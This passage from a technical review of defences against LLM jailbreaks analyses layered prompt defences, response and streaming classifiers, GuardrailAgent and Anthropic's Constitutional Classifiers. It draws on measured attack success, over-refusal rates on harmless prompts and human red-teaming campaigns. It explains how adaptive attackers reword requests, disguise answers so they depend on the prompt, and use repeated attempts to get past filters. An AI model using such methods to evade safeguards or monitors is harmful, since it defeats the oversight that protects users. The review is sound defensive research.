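The researchers also had the judge label the responses that the rereading step withheld, to show what the system would have released with the delimiters and reminder alone. With fixed prompts, the delimiters and reminder cut attack success on Qwen from 34.0% to 18.3%, and the rereading step cut it further to 9.7%. On Llama, the rate fell from 21.7% to 6.0% and then to 4.0%.

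The response check therefore accounts for about 35% of the total reduction on Qwen and 11% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues credit it with almost all of the layered defence's advantage, but they measure that advantage against spotlighting alone. On Qwen, the advantage is 10.6 percentage points, and the response check accounts for 8.6 of them.

The check was a weak filter on both models, letting through 29 of the 55 harmful responses that reached it on Qwen and 12 of 18 on Llama. The researchers attribute the layered defence's better performance on Llama partly to how well each model judges its own output, but these counts give that explanation little support. The self-reminder alone did much better on Llama than on Qwen, so the prompt measures probably made most of the difference.

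False refusals also differed between the models. The next table counts refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

| System | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24 | 20 |
| Self-reminder | 27 | 57 |
| Spotlighting | 31 | 34 |
| Layered defence without its response check | 33 | 60 |
| Complete layered defence | 49 | 64 |

The layered defence added 25 refusals on Qwen, 16 of them from the response check, and 44 on Llama, 4 of them from the response check. The response check therefore caused most of the added refusals on Qwen but few on Llama. The researchers conclude that the prompt measures cause most of the unwanted refusals, but they base this on total refusals, 49 on Qwen and 64 on Llama, which include prompts that the undefended models refuse anyway. The complete defence hardly changed how often the models refused XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which rose from 88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen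 and from 96.5% to 98.0% on Llama.

### The missing response-only test

These figures for the response check all come from fixed prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues never ran the adaptive attacker against the response check on its own, so their experiment can't show whether the check resists repeated attempts better than a prompt-level defence does.

Any imperfect response filter will probably become less effective as the attacker keeps trying, because each new prompt produces a new response and the attacker needs only one harmful response to get through. Suppose a filter halves the chance of success per attempt from 18% to 9%. After ten independent attempts, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time instead of 86%, so the filter has removed less than a third of the successes.

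In the backtranslation experiments described earlier, PAIR ran live against a response-level filter, which worked well on Llama 2 but much less well on Vicuna. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested also withstood repeated attacks, but it only had to match known strings.

The layered defence also uses the guarded model as its own reviewer, so a model that fails to identify why a response is harmful may write it and then approve it. A stronger reviewer might do much better, but the study did not test one. It also did not test gradient suffixes, so its adaptive results apply only to fluent prompts written by a language model.

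Both guarded models are small. Small models are common in this research because attacks on leading commercial models succeed so rarely that a defence's effect is hard to measure, as Luo and Han found in pilot runs. Results may not carry over even between small models. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked.

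### What repeated attempts should do

The earlier formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, predicts a success rate of about 64% against the layered defence on Qwen, where the chance of success per attempt is p = 0.097 and k = 10. The observed rate was 45.0% (95% confidence interval 39.5% to 50.7%). The overestimate is larger for undefended Qwen, where the formula predicts 98% and the attacker reached 74.3%, and for the layered defence on Llama, where the formula predicts 34% and the attacker reached 11.7%.

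The main problem is that the formula describes a single request, while 9.7% is an average over 300 of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula for one request and then average it. If request i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected success rate over n requests is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^k

When the probability of success differs between requests, the share that succeed after repeated attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average probability. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts can add successes only on requests that were hard from the start.

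The next table shows four invented ways to spread difficulty over the requests. In all four, a single attempt succeeds about 9.7% of the time on average.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% for every request | 64% | 100% |
| 19.4% for half of the requests, 0% for the other half | 44% | 50% |
| Smooth spread, with many requests near 0% | 45% | 80% |
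| 100% for 9.7% of the requests, 0% for the rest | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The two middle rows both fit the results for the layered defence on Qwen, but they differ by 30 percentage points after 100 attempts. The observed rates at one and ten attempts therefore can't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who makes more attempts.

The smooth spread in the table is a Beta distribution, a standard two-parameter family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with α = 0.52 and β = 4.8. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

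Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.52, each doubling of the attempts removes about 30% of the requests that still hold out. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues also found that one attack can overtake another as the number of attempts increases. With one attempt each, random changes to the text of a request worked less often on GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate attack, but by 15 attempts the random changes worked more often.

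Repeating a plain request shows most clearly the effect of some requests being harder than others, because there is no attacking model to learn or get stuck. Luo and Han did this with 100 harmful requests on Llama 3. At least one attempt had succeeded for 16% of the requests after 5 tries, 22% after 15, 26% after 36 and 27% after 80. If all the requests had been equally difficult, 16% after 5 tries would have become about 94% after 80.

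A request that resists many attempts may still be jailbroken later. In data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, a long attack on Llama 3 8B eventually succeeded on each of 159 HarmBench prompts. Deep and colleagues also saw late failures when they attacked prompt-level defences meant to protect secrets. After 250 attacks on each, no defence had leaked everything, but scores later jumped from near zero to 0.9 or more in a single round.

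Uneven difficulty may not explain the whole gap between 64% and 45%. The attacker made its ten attempts in one conversation, so they were not independent, and PAIR's attacking models tend to repeat themselves in long conversations. The 9.7% also comes from HarmBench's prompts rather than the attacker's own. This difference in prompts probably matters less, since the attacker's first-attempt success rate was within seven percentage points of the fixed-prompt rate in every configuration.

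### Learning or just trying again?

Bayoumi and colleagues tested whether the attacker benefited from reading the responses. They reran the attack on Qwen with 100 of the requests, hid the responses, and told the attacking model only that each attempt had failed.

| Defence | Fixed prompts | Ten attempts, responses hidden | Ten attempts, responses visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 70% | 72% |
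| Layered defence | 11% | 41% | 48% |

Most of the rise remained when the attacker saw no responses. Neither difference between hidden and visible responses is statistically significant, though a test with 100 requests could easily miss a real effect of 7 points. If the result holds, an operator gains little by making refusals less informative and should gain more by limiting the number of attempts.

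The attacking model still wrote a new prompt each time, so this control doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of plain repetition. Repetition alone can work well. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a successful attack, compared with 31% in the benchmark's own single-attempt test. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% overstates the danger.

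Retries also give the judge more chances to report a false success, and a single one ends the run. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as successes, ten attempts would produce a false success for nearly 10% of the requests that never got a harmful answer. Such errors can distort comparisons between defences even when one judge scores them all, although Bayoumi and colleagues argue that using one judge prevents this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

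### Do prompt defences fail together?

Under the adaptive attack on Qwen, 73% of the requests that succeeded against spotlighting also succeeded against the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared weakness, since both defences rely on the model to follow an added instruction. They use this weakness to explain why adding a response check helps more than adding another prompt defence.

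The explanation is plausible, but the 73% is weak evidence for it. The attacker beat the self-reminder on 60.3% of all requests, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%. Repeating the attack on the undefended model and the layered defence with a new random seed left the totals at 72 and 48 out of 100, but changed the outcome for about a quarter of the requests. If that rate of change applies to both systems, two runs against the same system share roughly 74% to 83% of their successes, so the 73% overlap between two different defences is no higher than the overlap between repeated runs.

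Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built an experiment around this kind of control. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, attacking each separately with a genetic search for fluent prompts, and recorded which of 100 requests succeeded. Two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 means they succeeded on exactly the same requests. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Among the pairs without the guard classifier, 71% of the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model, so most of their overlap came from some requests being easier than others.

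The experiment also shows that separate tests of safeguards poorly predict how they perform together. With the guard classifier left out, 47% of the requests had succeeded against every one of the other six safeguards in separate attacks, but 57% succeeded when the researchers attacked the six together. All seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, although only 60% had triggered a refusal from at least one safeguard tested alone. Bayoumi and colleagues were therefore right to attack their layered defence as a whole.

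Alotaibi and Ahmed then replaced the genetic search with a language model that read each response and rewrote the prompt. The language model had about a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Language model rewriting its prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity-type filter | 72% | 24% |
| Prompt that encourages refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
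| Guard classifier on prompt and response | 3% | 19% |

The guard classifier cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but cut the language model's only from 22% to 19%. The researchers explain that the genetic search only combined stock sentences around the original request, which the classifier recognised, while the language model reworded the request until it looked harmless. The classifier checked both the prompt and the response, so each successful attack got past both checks. The added prompt that encourages refusals was useless against the genetic search but was the best safeguard against the language model. The comparison with the undefended model is rough because the searches against defended systems started from prompts found without a defence.

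### GuardrailAgent's adaptive tests

A prompt-level defence can also be much stronger than a reminder. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, a language model checks the prompt against summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. A separate stage compares the guarded model's response with about 900 responses from past jailbreaks.

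GuardrailAgent's prompt stage caught 86.3% of the fixed jailbreaks that had drawn harmful responses from the small model ChatGLM3-6B, while AutoDefense, which reads only the response, caught 47.3%. The test somewhat favoured GuardrailAgent because its stored prompts include examples from some of the same attacks. GuardrailAgent flagged only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It was weaker against prompts that an LLM refines over repeated attempts, detecting 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks and 78% to 91% of TAP attacks, depending on the guarded model.

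Chang and colleagues ran two tests that they call adaptive. In one, they added five standard prompt-injection suffixes to the jailbreak prompts, hoping to make the prompt stage return "uncertain". Detection stayed between 85.9% and 93.1%, compared with 93.1% without a suffix. They fixed the suffixes in advance, so the attack did not change after a failure.

In the other test, GPT-4o-mini replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if the prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the comparison with stored prompts, 48 got past the whole prompt stage, and 20 (1.4%) produced a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

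The attack did worse after adapting, so it is a poor test of the defence. The rewriting used only the similarity score as feedback, not whether the language model in the prompt stage blocked the prompt or whether the guarded model complied. A real attacker would also have kept the original prompts that worked, so the success rate could not have fallen below 4.9%. The test shows that evading the similarity search is not enough to defeat GuardrailAgent, but a PAIR attacker with ten attempts against the complete system could still do much better.

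The defender can learn from repeated attempts too. When GuardrailAgent's response stage catches an attack that its prompt stage missed, the system stores the prompt for future comparisons. The prompt stage started with no stored examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. Storing prompts worked well against fixed templates but much less well against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more. An attack that both stages miss also isn't stored. In the test on ChatGLM3-6B, the response stage caught only 15.9% of the successful jailbreaks that got past the prompt stage.

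## Classifiers that stop a response while it is being written

Chatbots usually stream a response, showing it word by word as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for an operator whose filter needs the complete response. The operator can hold the text back until the filter has finished, which makes the user wait for the whole answer. Or the operator can stream the text and withdraw it if the filter flags it, but by then the user may have copied it.

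An operator can avoid this choice by filtering the unfinished response. A response-level filter runs once, after the last token, while a token-level filter runs after every token. *SentGuard* (2026) treats these as two extremes and instead checks at the end of each sentence. If a speech by the old painter had 200 tokens in ten sentences, the response-level filter would run once, the token-level filter 200 times, and SentGuard ten times. Checking every token allows the earliest stop, but the classifier often has to classify an incomplete sentence.

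Token-level filters are fairly new outside the large companies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open classifier that labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it is generated. The report notes that mainstream open guard models still classified only finished responses.

### Judging an unfinished response

An ordinary filter does badly on unfinished text. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge complete responses, then ran it after every token. They also trained a streaming monitor of the same size, using labels for individual words as well as whole responses. When judging token by token, both systems stopped a response only after flagging a set number of tokens, between 1 and 10.

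| Classifier | When it judges | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete responses | At the end | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on complete responses | After every token | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming monitor | After every token | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The ordinary classifier stopped more than a third of the harmless responses when it was run after every token. Each token gives it another chance to raise a false alarm, and it has to classify fragments unlike anything in its training data. An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more flagged tokens before a response is stopped. In the researchers' tests, this raised the monitor's precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered its recall from about 99% to 91%.

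The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. But it also reads the prompt, which in this dataset is a strong indicator of whether the response is harmful. Harmful prompts led to 98.8% of the harmful responses and only 37.5% of the harmless ones. The 18% figure therefore doesn't show how early a filter could detect harm from the response alone.

### Anthropic's written rules

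*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic whose output classifier reads only the response and scores it at every token. A separate input classifier reads the prompt, so the system combines a prompt-level defence with a response-level filter. The researchers expected the output classifier to stop many common jailbreaks, including GCG, and cite the Purple Problem paper in support.

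They targeted universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain. The domain was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. One for the paint chatbot could forbid recipes for purple and permit recipes for green, the history of purple dye and advice on cleaning brushes. The researchers turn the list into training data in four steps:

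1. A "helpful-only" model, which will assist with any request, writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses.
2. Another model call removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further processing multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless questions and responses from other sources.

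Adding training data from the permitted categories improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained the general harmless pool. This is probably because the researchers set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms within a limit. A classifier that can't tell permitted content from similar prohibited content needs a very lenient threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

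This method also makes the policy fairly easy to change. To forbid orange as well, the operator would edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without changing the guarded model.

### A score for every token

After token t, the output classifier computes a score p_t between 0 and 1 from the tokens so far. The score estimates the probability that the whole response, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as p_t exceeds a threshold.

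Let h be 1 if a complete training response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The training loss is

loss = Σ_t ℓ(h, s_t) + λ × (loss for predicting the next token)

where ℓ(h, s_t) is −log s_t for a harmful response and −log(1 − s_t) for a harmless one. The second term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, with a weight λ, and acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting. Since h describes the whole response, a low score on an innocent opening costs something if harm follows later. This teaches the classifier to forecast.

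The value s_t starts out as the current score p_t and gradually becomes the running maximum, M_t = max(p₁, …, p_t):

s_t = (1 − ω)p_t + ωM_t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The running maximum matches the system in use, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

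Suppose the painter's speech begins "For plums, mix red with blue" and the threshold is 0.80. The scores in the table are invented, with one score per word for simplicity.

| Word | Score | Running maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.03 | 0.03 | Shown |
| plums | 0.10 | 0.10 | Shown |
| mix | 0.30 | 0.30 | Shown |
| red | 0.55 | 0.55 | Shown |
| with | 0.45 | 0.55 | Shown |
| blue | 0.92 | 0.92 | Withheld, and the response stops |

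The user sees only "For plums, mix red with". If the next word had been "white", the classifier's score might have dropped to 0.05 and the response would have continued.

In training on the harmless version, the loss at "white" would be −log(0.95), or about 0.05, if it used only the current score. With the running maximum, it is −log(0.45), or about 0.80, and the loss at every later word is at least as high. Because an early spike raises the loss for the rest of a harmless response, the classifier learns to wait for stronger evidence before giving a high score.

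As with erase-and-check, every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, so a streaming classifier needs a very low error rate per token. Responses in Anthropic's sample of ordinary traffic averaged 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the system would cut off about 6% of harmless responses.

Harmless openings are also hard to score. If half of the training responses that begin "For plums, mix red with" go on to give the recipe, the loss pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different loss to avoid this and averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. It also reads the prompt, because some harmful responses look harmless without it.

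Streaming also made the 2025 system somewhat less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier performed better when it gave its verdict as the next token after a written description of the task than when it produced a number through an added output layer. They used the better method for the input classifier but chose the number for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

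The output classifier's verdict on a given response still doesn't depend on the prompt, so the second premise of the argument for response filters holds. But a blocked user now keeps the opening of the response. Unlike a stock refusal, this shows an attacker where the text broke off, so they can guess which words raised the score.

Some commercial models now use these filters. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers can stop a response partway on Claude 4 and later models. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, because continuing the same conversation leads to more refusals.

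*Predict, Don't React* (2026) also trains a classifier to forecast harm. For each unfinished response, it samples several possible continuations and uses their expected harm as the training target, whereas Sharma and colleagues use only the continuation that the model actually wrote. On streamed responses, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for a streaming Qwen3Guard model of the same size. The gain is small, but the method doesn't need anyone to mark the exact token at which a response becomes harmful.

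### Two months of human attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers built from the same model. The attackers knew how the system was designed. They could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

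There were 183 active participants, defined as people with at least 15 queries and three blocks. The paper's figure of more than 3,000 hours is conservative. The estimate from usage logs has a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a helpful-only model gives, and nine answered more than six. When answers needed a similar level of detail to the model's, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

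One report had seemed to answer everything because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. A streaming filter can therefore fail even when its scores are right.

The most successful participants mainly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or asked for very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. PAIR also automates rewording, and some participants used language models to help write their attacks.

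The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That makes the result much less impressive, since a system that refuses so many requests is much easier to defend. The result shows that classifiers can withstand long attacks by well-paid people at a refusal rate no operator would accept.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry most about non-experts who need help with every step of a long process. In their simple model, a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Someone using an unguarded system finishes a 50-step process 7.7% of the time. If the guarded system gives full detail on 60% of steps and half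 detail on the rest, which is roughly what the best participant achieved, the chance per step is 77% and the chance of finishing is about two in a million.

The model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a mistake, and the researchers call it illustrative. The model also supports Willison's objection for more knowledgeable attackers. Someone who needs help with only five steps would complete them 27% of the time with the guarded system and 77% of the time with an unguarded one.

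In a week-long public demonstration of the classifiers in February 2025, one participant did find a universal jailbreak.

### What each classifier added

To measure each part of the system, Sharma and colleagues reran a random 10% of the prompts from the human attacks. They counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

| System | Attack success rate |
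|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even for the helpful-only model, probably because the attackers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Many prompts no longer asked for what the grader checked for.

The input classifier removed about 12 percentage points and the output classifier another 1.5. These figures don't measure the classifiers' relative usefulness, because the output classifier came second, when only 2 points were left to remove. It removed three quarters of them, and might have accounted for most of the total reduction if it had come first.

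The comparison does not include the output classifier alone, so it does not directly measure how well a pure response-level filter works. The other figures set only loose limits on its performance. With only the output classifier, attacks would succeed 0.5% of the time if it caught everything the input classifier caught, and about 12.5% of the time if it caught none of those attacks. The results therefore show that a response filter is a worthwhile addition to a prompt filter, but not which of the two is stronger.

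The prompts also came from people who were attacking both classifiers at once. A participant who expected the input classifier to block a plain question would have disguised it, but might have written a quite different prompt against the output classifier alone. Rerunning the same prompts can't show what that participant would have written.

### A version that operators could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system, limited to chemical weapons. They greatly expanded the permitted categories, added training data and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. To test it, they combined known jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translations and rewording, and kept only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model.

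These prompts succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Some were designed to get past classifiers, but all were set before testing began. The researchers had also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may make the classifiers look slightly more effective than they are.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, describes the rise as not statistically significant. People who work in chemistry would notice it more, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. On real users' conversations about chemistry, they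 blocked 3.4% more requests than the model refused by itself. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

The two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both use the same small model and generate almost no text, so their costs are roughly proportional to the number of tokens they process. In the traffic sample, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. The output classifier therefore accounts for about 3% of the added cost, or 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points.

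The operator still pays for responses that the filter withholds, but checking responses costs very little when they are so much shorter than prompts. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each response once. This is reasonable for streaming too, because the classifier can store its earlier calculations and process only each new token.

### Stopping too late

A classifier that flags a harmful response only at its last token counts as fully successful on an ordinary test, even though the user has already read almost all of the response. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 responses to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had flagged an attack, they cut the response at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text the user would have seen. That text was already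 harmful in 117 cases.

They report this as 1.17% of all attempts, which is correct for the whole system but understates how often the output classifier is late, because the 10,000 attempts include all those that the input classifier blocked. If 1,000 of the attacks had been flagged only by the output classifier, for example, it would have been too late in nearly 12% of them. Counting both the 117 late stops and the 330 responses that the system never blocked, up to 4.5% of attempts could have obtained harmful text.

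### Why held-out attacks were easier to catch

The jailbreak dataset included 5,681 attempts built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. A classifier would normally do worse on such attacks than on familiar ones. The output classifiers did better. Sharma and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest two reasons:

- The new techniques change the prompt, which the output classifier never reads.
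- The held-out set seemed to contain more jailbreaks that impair the guarded model. Its responses may then look strange, which would make them easier to flag.

The first reason is the central argument for response filters, and the result fits the premise that different attacks obtain similar responses. But that premise predicts that an output classifier will do about equally well on old and new attacks, so it can explain why performance didn't fall but not why it rose.

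The second reason could explain the rise, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis based on preliminary experiments. It is also less encouraging for defenders, because the advantage would last only as long as jailbreaks keep spoiling the responses.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions in biology and other sciences and compared the accuracy of five Claude models with and without them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. If output classifiers do perform well because jailbroken responses look strange, most of that advantage should disappear as the models they guard improve.

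The damage also depends on the attack. Complicated ciphers did the most damage, especially to the weaker models, because a model that fails to decode the question can't answer it. GCG suffixes did almost no damage to any of the five models. Clumsy writing is therefore unlikely to reveal a GCG attack to a response filter, although the plain instructions that GCG tends to obtain may be easy to recognise anyway. For PAIR and TAP, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier tests on older models in which accuracy fell by more than 90%. Part of that loss may come from the rewriting, since an attacking model that rewords a question can easily change the correct answer.

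Accuracy is only a rough guide to how suspicious a response looks, because a fluent answer looks normal even if it contains a wrong number, and a correct answer looks odd if it is written in cipher. A more direct test would separate spoiled from intact responses to the same attack and compare how often the output classifier flags each group.

A large enough input classifier might also lose much of its disadvantage against unfamiliar attacks. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, the larger ones showed a smaller performance gap between familiar and held-out prompts.

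## Responses that cannot be understood without the prompt

Suppose a user asks the paint chatbot, "Which pair makes purple, red and yellow or red and blue?" and it answers, "The second." That answer tells the user how to make purple. Another user asks which of two trains goes to York and gets the same answer. A filter that checks only the response has to release both answers or block both. More training would not help, because only the prompts differ.

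Let π(y) be the share of cases in which the response y is harmful when read with its prompt. If blocking a harmless response is as bad as releasing a harmful one, the best response-level filter blocks y when π(y) is above one half, and its error rate on y is min(π(y), 1 − π(y)). If the response "The second." reveals a recipe once in 1,000 times, the filter should always release it, and so it misses every harmful case. An exchange classifier, which also takes the prompt as input, can classify both the harmful and the harmless cases correctly.

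Short answers like this reveal little, since the user already had to list the recipe as an option. The objection is more serious when the prompt defines how to read the chatbot's answer, because a long, innocent-looking text can carry detailed instructions for a reader who knows the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) reports that attackers used disguised answers against Anthropic's 2025 design, in which one classifier reads the prompt and another reads only the response. It adds that many disguised answers can still be understood without the prompt. A response filter could learn to recognise those, but training would not let it understand an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt.

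### What concealment costs the attacker

A model that has to disguise its answer tends to give a worse one. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

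Errors on this scale would ruin a long process in which every step has to be right. However, neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the kind of concealment that defeats a response-level filter would degrade a model's answers. Because the two attacks did different amounts of damage, Cunningham and colleagues also warn that others may do less. Attacks may also do less damage to stronger models, as Zhu and colleagues found with other jailbreaks.

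### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in its context. They expected this to help with hidden requests as well as disguised answers, because the guarded model often has to reassemble a hidden request in its response, which the classifier also scores. The new classifier needed no special training, since they just kept running their input classifier on the response after the prompt.

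Giving the filter the prompt also means that the attacker's text can influence the verdict. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that a check in a separate context is harder to defeat "because the attacker's text is not there to argue with". Llama Guard performed better with the prompt in the AutoDefense experiments, but Llama Guard 3 still missed most SequentialBreak attacks on GPT-3.5.

### Thirteen failures against two

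To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack them. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table also covers two systems the researchers built later, which use less compute. Compute is shown relative to the separate classifiers.

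| System | Guarded model | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
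| Probe, then an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about one in five. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises the chance to about one in four.

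The three systems that read exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the true rate had never changed, a result this favourable to them would occur only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence of an improvement but weaker evidence that reading the exchange caused it, because the researchers also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and grading criteria, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The lower payments could reduce the number of vulnerabilities people report, since an attack needs to answer only six of the eight questions to count as a vulnerability.

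The guarded models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. They may be right, but the two models could differ in how often they refuse and how well they carry out elaborate instructions.

The size of the classifier is a more serious problem for the comparison. The older system checked responses with a model smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the exchange classifier, which checked every response, was built from Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from seeing the prompt. Testing an output classifier of the same size would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't test a response-level filter on its own, since the older system checked prompts too.

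The exchange classifier refused about half as much ordinary traffic as the separate classifiers did, so its better performance did not come from being stricter. However, the two refusal rates come from different periods of use.

Universal jailbreaks also became rarer. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against the single exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants found none against the two later systems. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

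The final system has a clear advantage in cost, but the discovery of only one vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of attacks is too little evidence to rank it above the others. A system with the single exchange classifier's vulnerability rate would have one or none in 198,000 queries about half the time.

### A cheap first stage

Most traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front and sent only the exchanges it flagged to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the threshold for flagging can be very low. If the first stage misses an attack, the second stage can't catch it.

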